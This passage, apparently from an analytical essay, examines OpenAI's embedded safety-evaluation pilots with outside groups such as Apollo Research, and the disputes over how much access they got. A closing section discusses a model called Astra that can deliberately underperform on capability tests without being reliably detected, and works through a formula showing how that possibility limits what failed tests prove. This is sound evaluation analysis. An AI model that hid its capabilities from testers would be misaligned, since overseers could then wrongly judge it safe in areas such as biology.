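OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the access fell short.

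Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safety training or the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. It used that right within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", a description OpenAI disputes. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

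This dispute shows why the right to describe the conditions matters. If Apollo finds nothing after four months, readers will need to know whether it searched the whole training process or only a small part. Otherwise, OpenAI could present a narrow search as a clean result.

The pilots also leave most of OpenAI's capability ratings unchecked. OpenAI asked the four organisations to look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Nobody in the programme appears to be responsible for deciding whether Astra is really below Critical in biology. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which has the expertise to question a biology result, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

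### If a model holds back

OpenAI acknowledges in its system card and a separate safety overview that Astra can deliberately underperform on a test without the company reliably noticing. OpenAI found this by instructing the model to underperform, and has not reported that Astra did so in the biology tests. Even so, the possibility makes a low score less informative.

Take Kaur's example of a good test, with pass rates of 90 per cent above the threshold and 10 per cent below it. Suppose there is also a probability s that a model above the threshold would deliberately fail every time. After n failures, the odds that the model is below the threshold are multiplied by

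0.9ⁿ / (s + (1 − s) × 0.1ⁿ).

If the chance that a capable model deliberately fails the tests, s, is 10 per cent, two failures multiply the odds that the model lacks the capability by only about 7, compared with 81 if s is zero. However many tests the model fails, the multiplier can never exceed 1/s, which is 10 in this case. Ordinary elicitation doesn't raise this limit, because a better scaffold or a larger token budget only helps a model that is trying to succeed. To raise it, the developer has to reduce s, either with evidence about the model's motives or with a training method that makes holding back difficult.

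A negative result about misuse by people is somewhat more reliable than one about a model acting on its own, because a model that hides a biological skill from testers may also hide it from a terrorist, unless it can tell them apart. METR's agreement that misalignment risk is low rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, but a model misaligned enough to be dangerous would also have a reason to appear less capable than it is. Anthropic lists this uncertainty as the first limitation of its risk argument. Its first supporting claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it acknowledges that they might have stronger ones than it believes.

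Everyday use provides some independent evidence. A model that concealed general research ability would have to do so in the daily work of thousands of engineers and customers as well as in a few tests. Everyday use provides less evidence about pathogen design, which hardly any customer asks for and which OpenAI's safeguards are meant to block.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires an allowance for this kind of underperformance if the company can't overcome it. For Astra, the allowance would matter most on the virus-shell test, where a score 14 per cent higher would cross the threshold. On the other three tests, Astra would have to be underperforming by much more for its full ability to cross the threshold.
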